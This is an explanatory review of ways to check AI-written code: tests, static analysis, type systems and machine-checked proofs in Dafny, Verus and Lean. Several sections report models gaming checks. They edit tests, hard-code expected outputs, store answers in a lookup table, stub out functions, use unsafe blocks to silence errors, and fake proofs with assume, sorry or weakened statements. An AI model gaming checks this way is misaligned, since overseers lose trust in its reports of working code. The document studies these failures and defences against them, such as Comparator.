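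These percentages come from small models and faults chosen to be hard to find, so they don't show how much a leading model of late 2026 would miss in ordinary work. The difference between them is more informative, since both sets of tests were run on the same kind of fault. Even the better set missed three quarters of the faults. Hiding the code removes one source of error, but a model that misreads the task when it writes the code may misread it again when it writes the tests. Mistakes that an author and a checker tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't remove them.

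HumanEval+, one of the three problem sets, comes from EvalPlus, a 2023 project that extended the older HumanEval benchmark because wrong programs had been passing its tests. EvalPlus added many more test inputs and used a correct reference solution to get the expected outputs. Someone commissioning new software has no such solution, so the expected outputs are harder to get than the inputs.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) counted useful tests instead of faults found. Models wrote tests from buggy code and from the repaired version. On average, only 2.98% of the tests written from buggy code failed on the buggy version and passed on the repaired one. The share is low partly because most tests of a function exercise parts that work. But models also wrote substantially more tests that passed on the buggy version and failed on the repaired one when they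 had seen the buggy code than when they had seen the repaired code. Reasoning models tended to write more of these tests than other models did, so better reasoning is not an obvious solution.

Some tools try to avoid this problem by having a model describe the code in words and then generating tests from the description. *LLM-Based Test Generation* points out that the description still derives from the code, including its faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) instead took expected results from the original specification of the intended behaviour. This improved fault detection, but the tests were still not reliable, and people still had to check the expected results. That supports the Thoughtworks technologist's view that people should at least keep up with the test code. A person can often judge whether −2 is the right answer for the inputs −5 and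 −2 much faster than whether a function is right, but this advantage disappears if the model writes ten thousand lines of tests.

### Passing without meeting the specification

Good tests can also lose their value once a model is trying to pass them. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. In one problem, the correct count was 2 but the altered test required 3. The researchers told the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the two conflicted. Since no solution that followed the specification could pass the altered tests, every pass showed that a model had violated these instructions.

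On tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing existing projects with many files, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions with one altered test answer and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On short, self-contained problems with one altered answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the test files. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected value, counted calls to give different answers for the same input, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

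The prompt's wording greatly affected results on the short problems. When two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On the larger tasks, a looser prompt raised its pass rate only from 54% to 66%. Letting models stop and ask for a person worked better there, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought violations close to zero but worsened performance on the ordinary tasks. Read-only tests were a compromise that stopped models from editing the tests but not from cheating in other ways.

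In ordinary work the tests usually agree with the specification, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model would cheat on a normal task. They also come from 2025 models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied a more realistic situation, in which the tests are right but incomplete. Agents were given 30 large tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of individual features while working. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as a real user would, without adding requirements. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the hidden pass rate from the visible one.

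Nearly every agent did well on the visible tests, but often much worse on the hidden ones. This gap tended to grow with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks where it had more than 25,000. However, size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, and stronger models generally had smaller gaps.

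In the most blatant case, the agent's C compiler looked up stored answers instead of compiling programs. The agent had run the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler, and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure around the agent kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests.

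Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and never built the parts they needed to share. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't use columns its joining code had brought in. Zhao and colleagues count all such gaps as "reward hacking", which seems too broad, since the term usually means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure is meant to assess. *Countdown-Code* (2026) observes that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, since ordinary incompetence has the same result. The size of the gap matters more than its cause to someone deciding whether to leave the code unread.

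Showing the agents tests of combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it on the compiler task by 25 points. More tests help an agent that has missed a requirement it is able to meet.

### The C compiler that Claude agents wrote

A well-known dispute about fitting code to tests concerns a C compiler that 16 Claude agents wrote from scratch in Rust. A researcher at Anthropic set them the task in early 2026 and gave them little supervision. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that they produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel for three processor families and passed 99% of most compiler test suites, but it relied on GCC to compile the code for one early stage of booting Linux on x86 machines.

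Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because agents left alone will solve the wrong problem unless whatever judges their work is "nearly perfect". The kernel was difficult because it is one enormous test, and every agent got stuck on the same bug. Carlini used a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files compiled with the new compiler, and the script could narrow it down by recompiling some of them with GCC.

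Lattner, who created LLVM and the C compiler Clang, examined the code and described it in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) as real progress, about what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. But Lattner thought several design choices suggested that the code was optimised to pass tests rather than to build general abstractions. The most serious example appears in excerpts in *The Claude C compiler* (2026). C programs rely on system headers, files that declare the standard functions, and these are harder to parse than ordinary code. The compiler appeared to skip them and hard-code what its tests needed. Lattner concluded that it wouldn't generalise well beyond its test suite.

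*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by a developer of the proof assistant Lean, restates this without qualification, saying that the compiler "optimizes for passing tests, not for correctness" and will not generalise. It concedes that property-based testing would probably catch the hard-coding, but argues that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed testing strategy.

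The documentation for *Claude's C Compiler* has one human-written paragraph. In it, the author says that Claude was told to pass test cases, that none of the code had been validated for correctness, and that people should not use it.

Regehr (2026), whose research group created Csmith and a similar tool called YARPGen, tested whether the compiler generalises. In earlier tests, the compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 random programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr reduced each failing YARPGen program to a few lines and had OpenAI's Codex fix the bug. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no mistranslations, and neither did a similar run with Csmith. By the 3/*n* rule, the failure rate is below about 0.0015% for programs of the kind each tool generates.

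This counts against the strongest form of the criticism. Regehr notes that the compiler could easily have been so specialised for its original tests that it couldn't be repaired, and 11 small fixes would not have repaired a compiler that was just a lookup table. But the bugs were basic, of a kind that Regehr doesn't think the group ever found in GCC, and the compiler had passed 99% of the tests in its original suites despite them.

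The generators also cover only a subset of valid C. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that the compiler handled many obscure features well but failed to reject invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The compiler also contained code for a standard optimisation that, in a few trials, had no effect on its output. Tests that only check whether valid programs produce correct answers cannot detect either fault. Lattner was therefore right that the tests had shaped the compiler, but the resulting problems were more localised than "will not generalise" suggests.

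### The Bun port

Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator used Claude to translate it from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days and cost about $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product.

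Here the specification was the old program. Agents translated it file by file, keeping its structure, and other agents compared the results with the original. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged against either version. On Linux the suite had 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all platforms, with none skipped or deleted, and confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

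When told to get the code to compile, the agents took shortcuts, replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner changed the instructions, though the tests would have exposed many missing functions anyway.

Even so, the port introduced 19 known regressions. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Zig's `assert` always evaluates the expression inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` is left out of release builds, along with its expression. One such expression also registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading worked in debug builds but broke in certain cases in the release. In another regression, a temporary value left in the code cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

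The 60,624 tests were not random draws from real use, and the agents had edited the code until it passed them, so the 3/*n* rule's upper bound of 0.005% on the failure rate doesn't apply. Later use of the code is better evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner reports that barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) checked a copy of Claude Code in July and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it.

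Both projects had extensive tests independent of the new code, and both had an established program to compare with. But the Bun agents also had the old source code, so they could see what to do even where no test applied. The compiler agents had to work out untested behavior themselves. The Bun port is therefore a good precedent for translating working software, but a much weaker one for writing new software from a description.

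Since the merge, Sumner's team has fuzzed Bun's parsers continuously, and 100 billion runs have led to about 15 pull requests. Fuzzing would not have found the regression that printed a stray "r" after package names, because that bug didn't cause a crash.

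## Static analysis and type checking

Tests catch a fault only if one of their inputs triggers it. Static analysis, which examines code for faults without running it, can cover inputs that nobody thought to try. It also needs no program-specific oracle, because its rules describe things that are wrong in almost any program, such as reading outside an array.

### Four analyses of one function

Suppose a specification asks for a shop's total sales over the past seven days, leaving out refunds, which appear in the records as negative numbers. A model writes this C function:

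```
int week_total(const char *shop) {
    int week[7], total = 0;
    char cmd[200];
    snprintf(cmd, sizeof cmd, "./fetch %s > week.txt", shop);
    system(cmd);
    load("week.txt", week);
    for (int i = 0; i <= 7; i++)
        total += week[i];
    return week;
}
```

The function builds a command that runs another program, `fetch`, to save the shop's figures in a file. It then loads seven numbers from the file and adds them up. It contains four mistakes.

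A type checker works out the type of every expression and checks that each operation receives types it accepts. The function is declared to return a whole number, but its last line returns `week`, which C treats as the memory address of the array. A C compiler must report this mismatch, and the fix is to return `total`. The type checker reports no other errors, because `week[i]` is a whole number for any `i` and `cmd` is text regardless of what it contains.

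A pattern-based scanner parses the code into a syntax tree and searches it for suspicious patterns. One rule might match any call to `system` whose argument isn't fixed text. Here the rule finds a serious fault, because `system` passes its argument to the command shell. If someone enters the shop name `x; rm *`, the shell runs `rm *` and deletes files. But the rule doesn't check where the text came from, so it would also flag the call if every shop name came from a fixed list. It would miss the same fault if the call to `system` were in a library function that the scanner doesn't read.

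A data-flow analysis follows facts about values through a program. To find this fault, it marks every value that may come from outside the program. If another part of the program takes `shop` from a web request, the analysis marks `shop`, then marks `cmd` because `snprintf` copies `shop` into it, and raises an alert when `cmd` reaches `system`. Where two branches meet, it keeps the marks from both, and it re-analyses loops until the marks stop changing. If `shop` came from a fixed list of shops, the analysis would raise no alert. But it relies on lists of outside sources and dangerous functions, and Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) note in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* that fixed lists of this kind lead to both false alarms and missed faults.

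An abstract interpreter works through the program with sets of possible values instead of single values. A simple one stores a range for each variable. For the loop above, it calculates the range of `i` as follows:

| Stage | `i` before the test `i <= 7` | `i` inside the loop |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 |
| Second pass | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Upper limit keeps growing, so replace it with infinity | 0 to ∞ | 0 to 7 |
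| Recalculate from the range inside the loop | 0 to 8 | 0 to 7 |

This jump to infinity, called widening, ensures that the calculation finishes even for a loop that runs a billion times. The test then cuts the range back to 0 to 7. The array's seven elements have indexes 0 to 6, so the interpreter reports a possible read outside the array. If the programmer changes `<=` to `<`, the range inside the loop becomes 0 to 6, which proves that the read is safe on every run.

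Even after all these faults are repaired, the function still includes refunds in the total. None of the four analyses would report this, because no general rule about C programs covers refunds. A test with a negative number could catch it, and so might a model that compares the code with the written requirements.

### Soundness and false alarms

The abstract interpreter would probably also warn that `total` may grow too large for a C integer. Nothing in the function limits the numbers in the file, so a sound analysis must allow for enormous ones. This is a false alarm for a real shop. The tool's designers could remove it by assuming that loaded numbers are small, but then the tool would miss the overflow when a damaged file contains a huge number.

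Better engineering can reduce this conflict but can't remove it. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, if we take a program that never reads outside an array and add such a read at the very end, the new program reads outside an array exactly when the original finishes. A perfect checker for such reads could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

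An automatic checker that always gives an answer must miss faults or raise false alarms on some programs, though it can still be right about every program a particular team writes. Strict type checkers mostly allow false alarms, rejecting some correct programs, while scanners usually allow missed faults. Machine-checked proof avoids this trade-off by requiring a person or a model to supply the argument.

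### What scanners find in code from models

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) is the largest direct comparison with human code. The researchers took 787,562 functions from open-source projects, had models write each one again from its description, and ran Semgrep, a pattern-based scanner, to look for security weaknesses. The models were old, including GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, so the researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 hard tasks. The table shows the share of functions or tasks with at least one security finding.

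| Language | People, all functions | Older models, all functions | People, hard tasks | Claude Opus 4.8, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 5.7–8.0% | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Java | 3.0% | 6.1–19.6% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| C | 8.9% | 6.7–9.4% | 40.0% | 46.5% |

For Opus 4.8, the difference was clearly significant only in Python. On ordinary defects, Opus 4.8 was about equal to people, with 933 findings to their 947. The hard tasks were those on which at least two earlier models had several findings of the same kind. This selection probably makes models look worse relative to people than a random sample would.

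Models and people differ more clearly in the kinds of fault in their code than in the totals. In Python, Opus 4.8's code had 26 findings for command injection, the `system` fault above, compared with 8 for people's code. In C, the older models' code had fewer buffer overflows than people's but in most cases more race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of two operations. These models also often declared parameters they never used, perhaps because they copied them from the prompt.

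In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) scanned 302,600 AI-written commits that projects had accepted, covering Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and compared each file before and after the change. About 9% of commits introduced at least one issue. Of the issues, 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables or error handlers that catch everything, which make code harder to maintain but may not break it. Two of the researchers checked 99 findings by hand and found that 85.9% were real.

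In Liu and colleagues' study, AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added but introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. The most common security finding was path traversal, where an outsider's input can direct a program to the wrong file. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) also lists path traversal among the recurring weaknesses in 675 pull requests from agents, along with injection and inefficient text patterns. Liu and colleagues had no human commits for comparison, so their rates can't show whether the agents did worse than people would have.

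*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared projects before and after they adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, and found that new warnings per month rose in 16 of 20 categories. Warnings about naming and tidiness rose most. The counts are per project, so some of the rise may come from writing more code.

Code that triggers fewer scanner alerts isn't necessarily safer. Lunghi and colleagues compared the alerts of two scanners, Semgrep and the Python-specific Bandit, with separate measures of security. On one benchmark, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test, but the scanners flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs. On another, which its makers built from tasks that trigger alerts, the scanners flagged at least 80% of the insecure programs, but between 39% and 52% of the working programs they flagged were safe. This false-alarm figure is rough because a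 model judged safety on the second benchmark, and two human experts agreed on only 66% of a sample. The failures on the first benchmark are harder to dispute because they came from actual tests.

### Giving the findings back to the model

A scanner reports a line and a rule for each finding, so its output is easy to paste into a prompt. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) gave models up to three findings at a time and kept a revision only if it passed the visible tests and had fewer findings. With Claude Opus 5.5, the share of solutions with a security finding fell from 42.67% to 13.79%.

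BaxBench tests generated web servers by attacking them with working exploits. On this benchmark, the same loop raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure from 58.54% to 61.53%, a difference within the margin of error. Asking for four programs and using scanner findings to choose among those that passed the visible tests did about as well, at 60.50%. The loop was much better at removing scanner findings than at preventing successful attacks.

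Lunghi and colleagues intervened earlier, running Semgrep after each line the model wrote. When it raised an alert, their software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the finding to the prompt and let the model continue. On the benchmark built from alerts, this raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's share of working and secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%. But the same model reached 63.5% by criticising and revising its own code without a scanner. Two older Qwen models did not improve significantly, and often broke the program when a fix required restructuring.

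A false alarm can also do more harm to a model's code than to a person's, since developers often ignore alarms they think are wrong. BaxBench requires each server to accept connections from outside its own machine, a setting that a Semgrep rule flags as risky. The models were instructed to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task, but they still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, which left the server unreachable. Lunghi and colleagues conclude that such alerts should be filtered out before the model receives them.

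Both studies relied mainly on fast scanners. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) instead used CodeQL, which performs data-flow analysis, to guide repairs by GPT-5.4-mini. Success on hidden tests of function and security rose by 6.7 points, less than with feedback from running attacks against the code. More precise analysis may therefore help, though the studies' models and benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison.

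### Choosing a stricter language

Liu and colleagues counted 28,931 correctness faults, of which 23,856 were undefined variables or references. In one case, the agent Devin wrote code that passed a variable, `cache`, that it had never defined. Python reports such a mistake only when it runs the line, and the maintainers took 42 days to fix this one. In C or Rust, the program would not have compiled. Python programmers can get some of the same protection from mypy, a separate type checker, which Real Python's *How to Review AI-Generated Python Code Efficiently* recommends running before anyone reads the code.

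*Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) used CodeQL to scan GitHub files that their authors credited to AI tools. It found weaknesses at rates of 16–19% in Python, about 9% in JavaScript and 2.5–7% in TypeScript, which is JavaScript with types added. CodeQL applies the same rules to JavaScript and TypeScript, so the scanner doesn't cause the difference between them. Types may not cause it either, since people may use the two languages for different kinds of project.

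Rust's compiler does more of the checking. Every value has one owner, and the compiler tracks the references to it. It rejects a program if a reference could outlive its value, or if one part of the program could change a value while another part is using it. This prevents a large class of memory errors. Rust usually checks array indexes while the program runs. A Rust version of `week_total` that returned `week` would not compile. The faulty loop would stop the program at the eighth element instead of adding whatever came next in memory, but the command injection and the refunds would remain.

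Weaker models used to struggle badly with strict languages. In experiments reported in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Claude Haiku 3 produced no Rust that compiled, while Haiku 4.5 and every version of Sonnet produced correct Rust every time. When code fails to compile, the error message can be sent back to the model. *Generative Compilation* (2026) describes sending errors back while the model is still writing, before it builds more code on the mistake.

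Type errors account for many of these rejections. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) found that incompatible parameter types made up about 43% of models' errors in Rust and Java, but only 20–22% in C and C++. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that GitHub, which sells the coding assistant Copilot, says most compilation failures in model-written code are type errors. These figures don't measure how many faults remain in code that compiles.

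Models can also bypass the compiler's checks. Rust lets programmers mark a block `unsafe`, which allows operations that the compiler can't check. *AdaTrans* (2026), a paper on translating C to Rust, reports that models often use these blocks to silence errors, which gives up the protection that motivated the move to Rust. A team can set the compiler to reject unsafe blocks in its own code, but no compiler setting would have caught most of the Bun port's regressions, because they were valid Rust.

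## How machine-checked proof works and how often models succeed

A machine-checked proof covers every permitted input and can establish requirements specific to one program, such as the rule that `week_total` must leave out refunds. But someone has to state the requirement in formal notation and supply an argument that a machine can check.

### Proving a loop

A formal specification of a function usually has two parts. The precondition states what must be true when the function starts, and the postcondition states what must be true when it finishes. This Dafny function adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n*:

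```
method Sum(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. The formula is the usual shortcut for such sums. For example, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and 4 × 5 / 2 = 10.

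The loop may run any number of times, so the verifier can't check each pass separately. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass. Here the invariant is that *i* is between 0 and *n* and *s* is the sum of the numbers up to *i*. The verifier uses the invariant and the specification to generate proof obligations, statements it must prove before it accepts the code.

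The invariant must be true at the start, when *i* and *s* are both 0, and 0 × 1 / 2 = 0. Since the precondition rules out negative *n*, *i* is also between 0 and *n*.

Each pass must preserve the invariant. Suppose *s* = *i*(*i* + 1)/2 before a pass. The pass raises *i* by one and adds the new value to *s*, which gives

*i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1) = (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2.

This is the same formula with *i* + 1 in place of *i*. The pass runs only if *i* < *n*, so *i* can't rise above *n*.

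The invariant must also imply the postcondition when the loop ends. The loop stops when *i* is no longer less than *n*. Since *i* is never more than *n*, the two must then be equal, so *s* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which is the postcondition.

The verifier also has to show that the loop ends, because a loop that ran forever would never reach the point where the postcondition applies. This loop ends because *n* − *i* falls by one on each pass and can't go below zero.

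If a model swapped the two lines inside the loop, the function would return 3 for *n* = 3 instead of 6. The preservation obligation would fail, and the verifier would reject the code. But the verifier would also reject the correct function if someone deleted the invariant `0 <= i <= n`, because it could then prove only that *i* is at least *n* when the loop ends. So a rejection can mean that the code is wrong or that the proof lacks a fact.

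Dafny's `int` has no upper limit. In Rust, a signed 32-bit integer can't hold the sum once *n* reaches 65,536, so the precondition would have to require *n* to be below that.

### Solvers and proof assistants

Dafny, Verus (a verifier for Rust) and VeriFast (mainly for C and Java) send their obligations to an automatic solver, typically Z3. To check preservation in `Sum`, the solver searches for values of *i*, *n* and *s* for which the invariant holds before a pass through the loop but not after it. If the solver proves that none exist, the obligation holds. Multiplication and statements about "every element" can make this search very long, so the solver sometimes stops without proving an obligation that is true.

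The author then has to help the verifier with extra annotations. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a C function that adds a node to the end of a linked list. The function has 16 lines of code and needs 34 lines of annotation. VeriFast tracks which parts of memory each piece of code owns, and the annotations tell it when to expand the definition of a list and when to fold the definition up again. They also include a proof that two adjoining stretches of a list form one longer stretch.

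With a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the author supplies the proof itself. Commands called tactics generate many of the steps, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks all of them. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) argues that proof assistants suit language models better than solvers do. After a failed step, Lean shows exactly what remains to be proved, whereas a solver often returns only a timeout or a generic counterexample.

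Solvers save a lot of routine work. `Sum`, for example, needs only its two invariants. But *WybeCoder* (2026) notes that solvers handle many small obligations well but large compound statements poorly. They can also be sensitive to small changes in how a proof is arranged. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) warns that a program can fail verification as a whole even when each obligation passes on its own.

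Some tools combine a mainstream language with a proof assistant. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rust-Prover, which translates Rust into Lean. Each loop becomes a recursive function, and an addition that would overflow in Rust becomes a failure in Lean. Anyone can recheck the finished proof from its file, whereas a pass from Verus relies on a solver's result that nobody can recheck outside Verus. But users must also trust the translator. To test it, the team ran translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every output matched that of the original Rust.

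### Write, check and try again

A model usually works with these tools in a loop. It writes the code, the invariants and the proof, runs the checker, reads the errors and revises its work until the checker accepts it or the budget runs out. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a blog post by a compiler researcher, describes this loop in Rocq with Claude Opus 4.6. The model planned the proof, wrote an outline with gaps, then filled the gaps and corrected errors, sometimes for many hours unattended. It produced about 7,800 lines in four days, while a comparable proof had taken the researcher several months by hand. The researcher chose which obligation to tackle next and explained the reasoning when the model got stuck, but wrote no proof code.

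Seeing error messages helps a model more than extra tries do. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 specifications and correct Rust code for 200 problems and asked for proofs that Verus would accept. The model solved 20.5% of the problems when given ten independent attempts at each, and 48.5% when given ten rounds of repair, in which it saw its last failed proof and the errors.

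Finding the invariant is often the hard part. One of the problems that Serbanuta and colleagues took from VeriContest is to reverse the digits of a 32-bit integer and return 0 if the result doesn't fit. The program's loop moves digits one at a time from the old number to the new one. Claude Opus 5.5 found the invariant that, on each pass, the specification's own reversing function would produce the expected answer if it continued from the current state. The model finished the proof, about 150 lines of Lean, in around two minutes and three submissions.

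Older models sometimes needed many more tries on easier work. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 translate ten small Python programs into the language of the verifier Why3, with up to ten rounds of correction each. The model needed all ten rounds for a function that adds up an array, and it failed on bubble sort. Stronger models seem to need little beyond repeated checking and correction. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that an ordinary coding agent, given a checker and no special method of proof search, proved every targeted lemma in four existing collections of proofs.

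### Can a false proof get through?

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing proofs one of the best applications for language models. If a model invents nonsense, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. This is right about the steps of a proof. A model that got the algebra wrong in `Sum` could not talk its way past a solver or a kernel. But these tools also let authors declare facts without proving them, and a model can do that instead:

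```
method Sum(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  s := 0;
  assume {:axiom} s == n * (n + 1) / 2;
}
```

This function always returns 0, and Dafny accepts it because the last line tells Dafny to assume the postcondition. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives a similar example from a model's output. The function was supposed to check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The code looks correct, but the model's "proof" assumed exactly that property after the loop, so it established nothing about the code.

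Placeholders are another loophole. Lean has `sorry` and Rocq has `admit`, which let an author leave a gap in a proof and work on something else first. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor can show a tick beside a theorem even if a result it depends on contains `sorry`, but a command that lists the theorem's axioms reveals the gap. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), the last two placeholders in a proof hid a false assumption that certain variables could never coincide. The model could repair the proof once someone had found the problem.

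A model can also remove proof obligations instead of meeting them. In Verus, marking a function `external_body` makes the verifier accept its postcondition without checking its body. Deleting a postcondition or adding a precondition that no input can meet has a similar effect. The experience report's most worrying observation was that the model silently weakened statements to make them easier to prove. The problem was discovered when the main theorem had to be proved from those statements, but there might have been no such warning if the model had weakened the main theorem itself.

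Kleppmann's argument therefore holds only if the model cannot change what it has to prove or what it may assume. That is easier to enforce than good reasoning, because a program can look for forbidden features. Verus has a `--no-cheating` option that disallows the main ones. A plain text search would be too weak because these features can be disguised. Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) list examples in *TLA-Verus*, such as importing `admit` under another name or hiding `assume(false)` in a macro. Their software parses the original task and the submission, confirms that the specification and executable code are unchanged, and rejects any new feature that makes Verus accept a claim without proof.

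The definitions used in a specification also need protection. If a postcondition says that a list is sorted, a model could leave the postcondition unchanged and redefine "sorted" so that every list qualifies. Wesselink and colleagues therefore use a "contract lock", which records the approved specification and every definition it depends on.

### Rechecking against a fixed statement

Lean files pose a further risk because they can run arbitrary code while Lean processes them. A hostile file could change how Lean interprets a theorem or tamper with the computer doing the check. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This is sensible even if the model intends no harm, because a model working towards a pass can get around the check, as the agents that edited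 tests or stored their answers in a table did.

A tool called Comparator checks a model's proof against a statement the model cannot change. A person writes the theorem in a trusted file, and the model submits its proof separately. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, exports the finished proof, and replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), it accepts the proof only if the statement and every definition behind it match the trusted copy and the proof uses only permitted axioms. These checks catch placeholders, added assumptions and altered statements. That benchmark also runs the model and Comparator in separate containers without network access.

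People may then need to read very little. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026), about a difficult mathematical theorem, puts its main statements and the definitions they need into one file of 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the project's length. Readers who trust Lean's mathematical library need to examine only that file to know what the project proves. For verified software, the equivalent would be to read the specification but not the code or the proof.

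The result still depends on the kernel, Comparator, the sandbox and the trusted statement. Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes an option to run a second kernel, so that a false proof would have to pass both. Rechecking the proof cannot show whether the trusted statement matches what its author meant.

Strict checking takes time. *AXLE* (2026) timed three Lean checkers on 1,000 real requests. Its own took a median of less than a second, SafeVerify about 10 seconds, and Comparator about 96 seconds. AXLE's checker and SafeVerify agreed on 992 of the 999 requests where both reached a verdict. None of the requests wrongly passed AXLE's checker, although someone could deliberately construct one that would. A team could therefore use a fast checker while the model is working and run Comparator once at the end.

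### How often models succeed

Published success rates range from below 1% to 100%, so they mean little without the conditions behind them.

Fan and colleagues gave 303 C functions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each function came in three versions, which described its intended behaviour in English, in a partial formal contract or in a more complete one. Each model produced one output per version, and the verifier VeriFast accepted 855 of the 2,727 outputs (31.4%). In a sample of failures, 94% of the errors came from misusing VeriFast, such as its syntax or its treatment of memory. In one of the rarer logical errors, the invariant specified only that an array had ten elements, when the proof required ten zeros.

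*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested models on formal specifications and found that success rates differed widely between tools. On 157 tasks, GPT-5 solved 76.4% in Dafny but only 30.7% in Verus. On a separate set of 4,006 Lean tasks, it solved 38.0%. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested newer models on 423 of the benchmark's Lean specifications. Under the original procedure and without extended reasoning, the newer closed American models did about as well as their predecessors. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% when used with an agent that could search Lean's mathematical library and make up to 50 model calls per task.

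In CLEVER, a set of 161 short Lean problems, a model starts from an English description. It has to write a specification, prove it equivalent to a reference specification, write the function, and prove that the function meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that Claude Code running Opus 4.6 completed 59. It also reports that 80 of the reference specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators agreed. Of the 78 problems with a sound reference and no other defect, Claude Code proved its code correct on 70, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 did so on 72.

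VeriContest is a harder benchmark of 1,006 programming-competition problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 had the best overall result of ten models. In one attempt per problem, it wrote working code for 97.51% of the problems, a correct specification for 57.16%, and, when given the correct specification and code, an accepted proof for 13.82%. Working from the English description alone, it got all three right for 6.76%.

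In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues reported proofs for all 1,007 problems then in the benchmark. They restated the specifications for Rust-Prover, which turned them into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one. The median proof took 3.4 minutes. They also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it solved 49.

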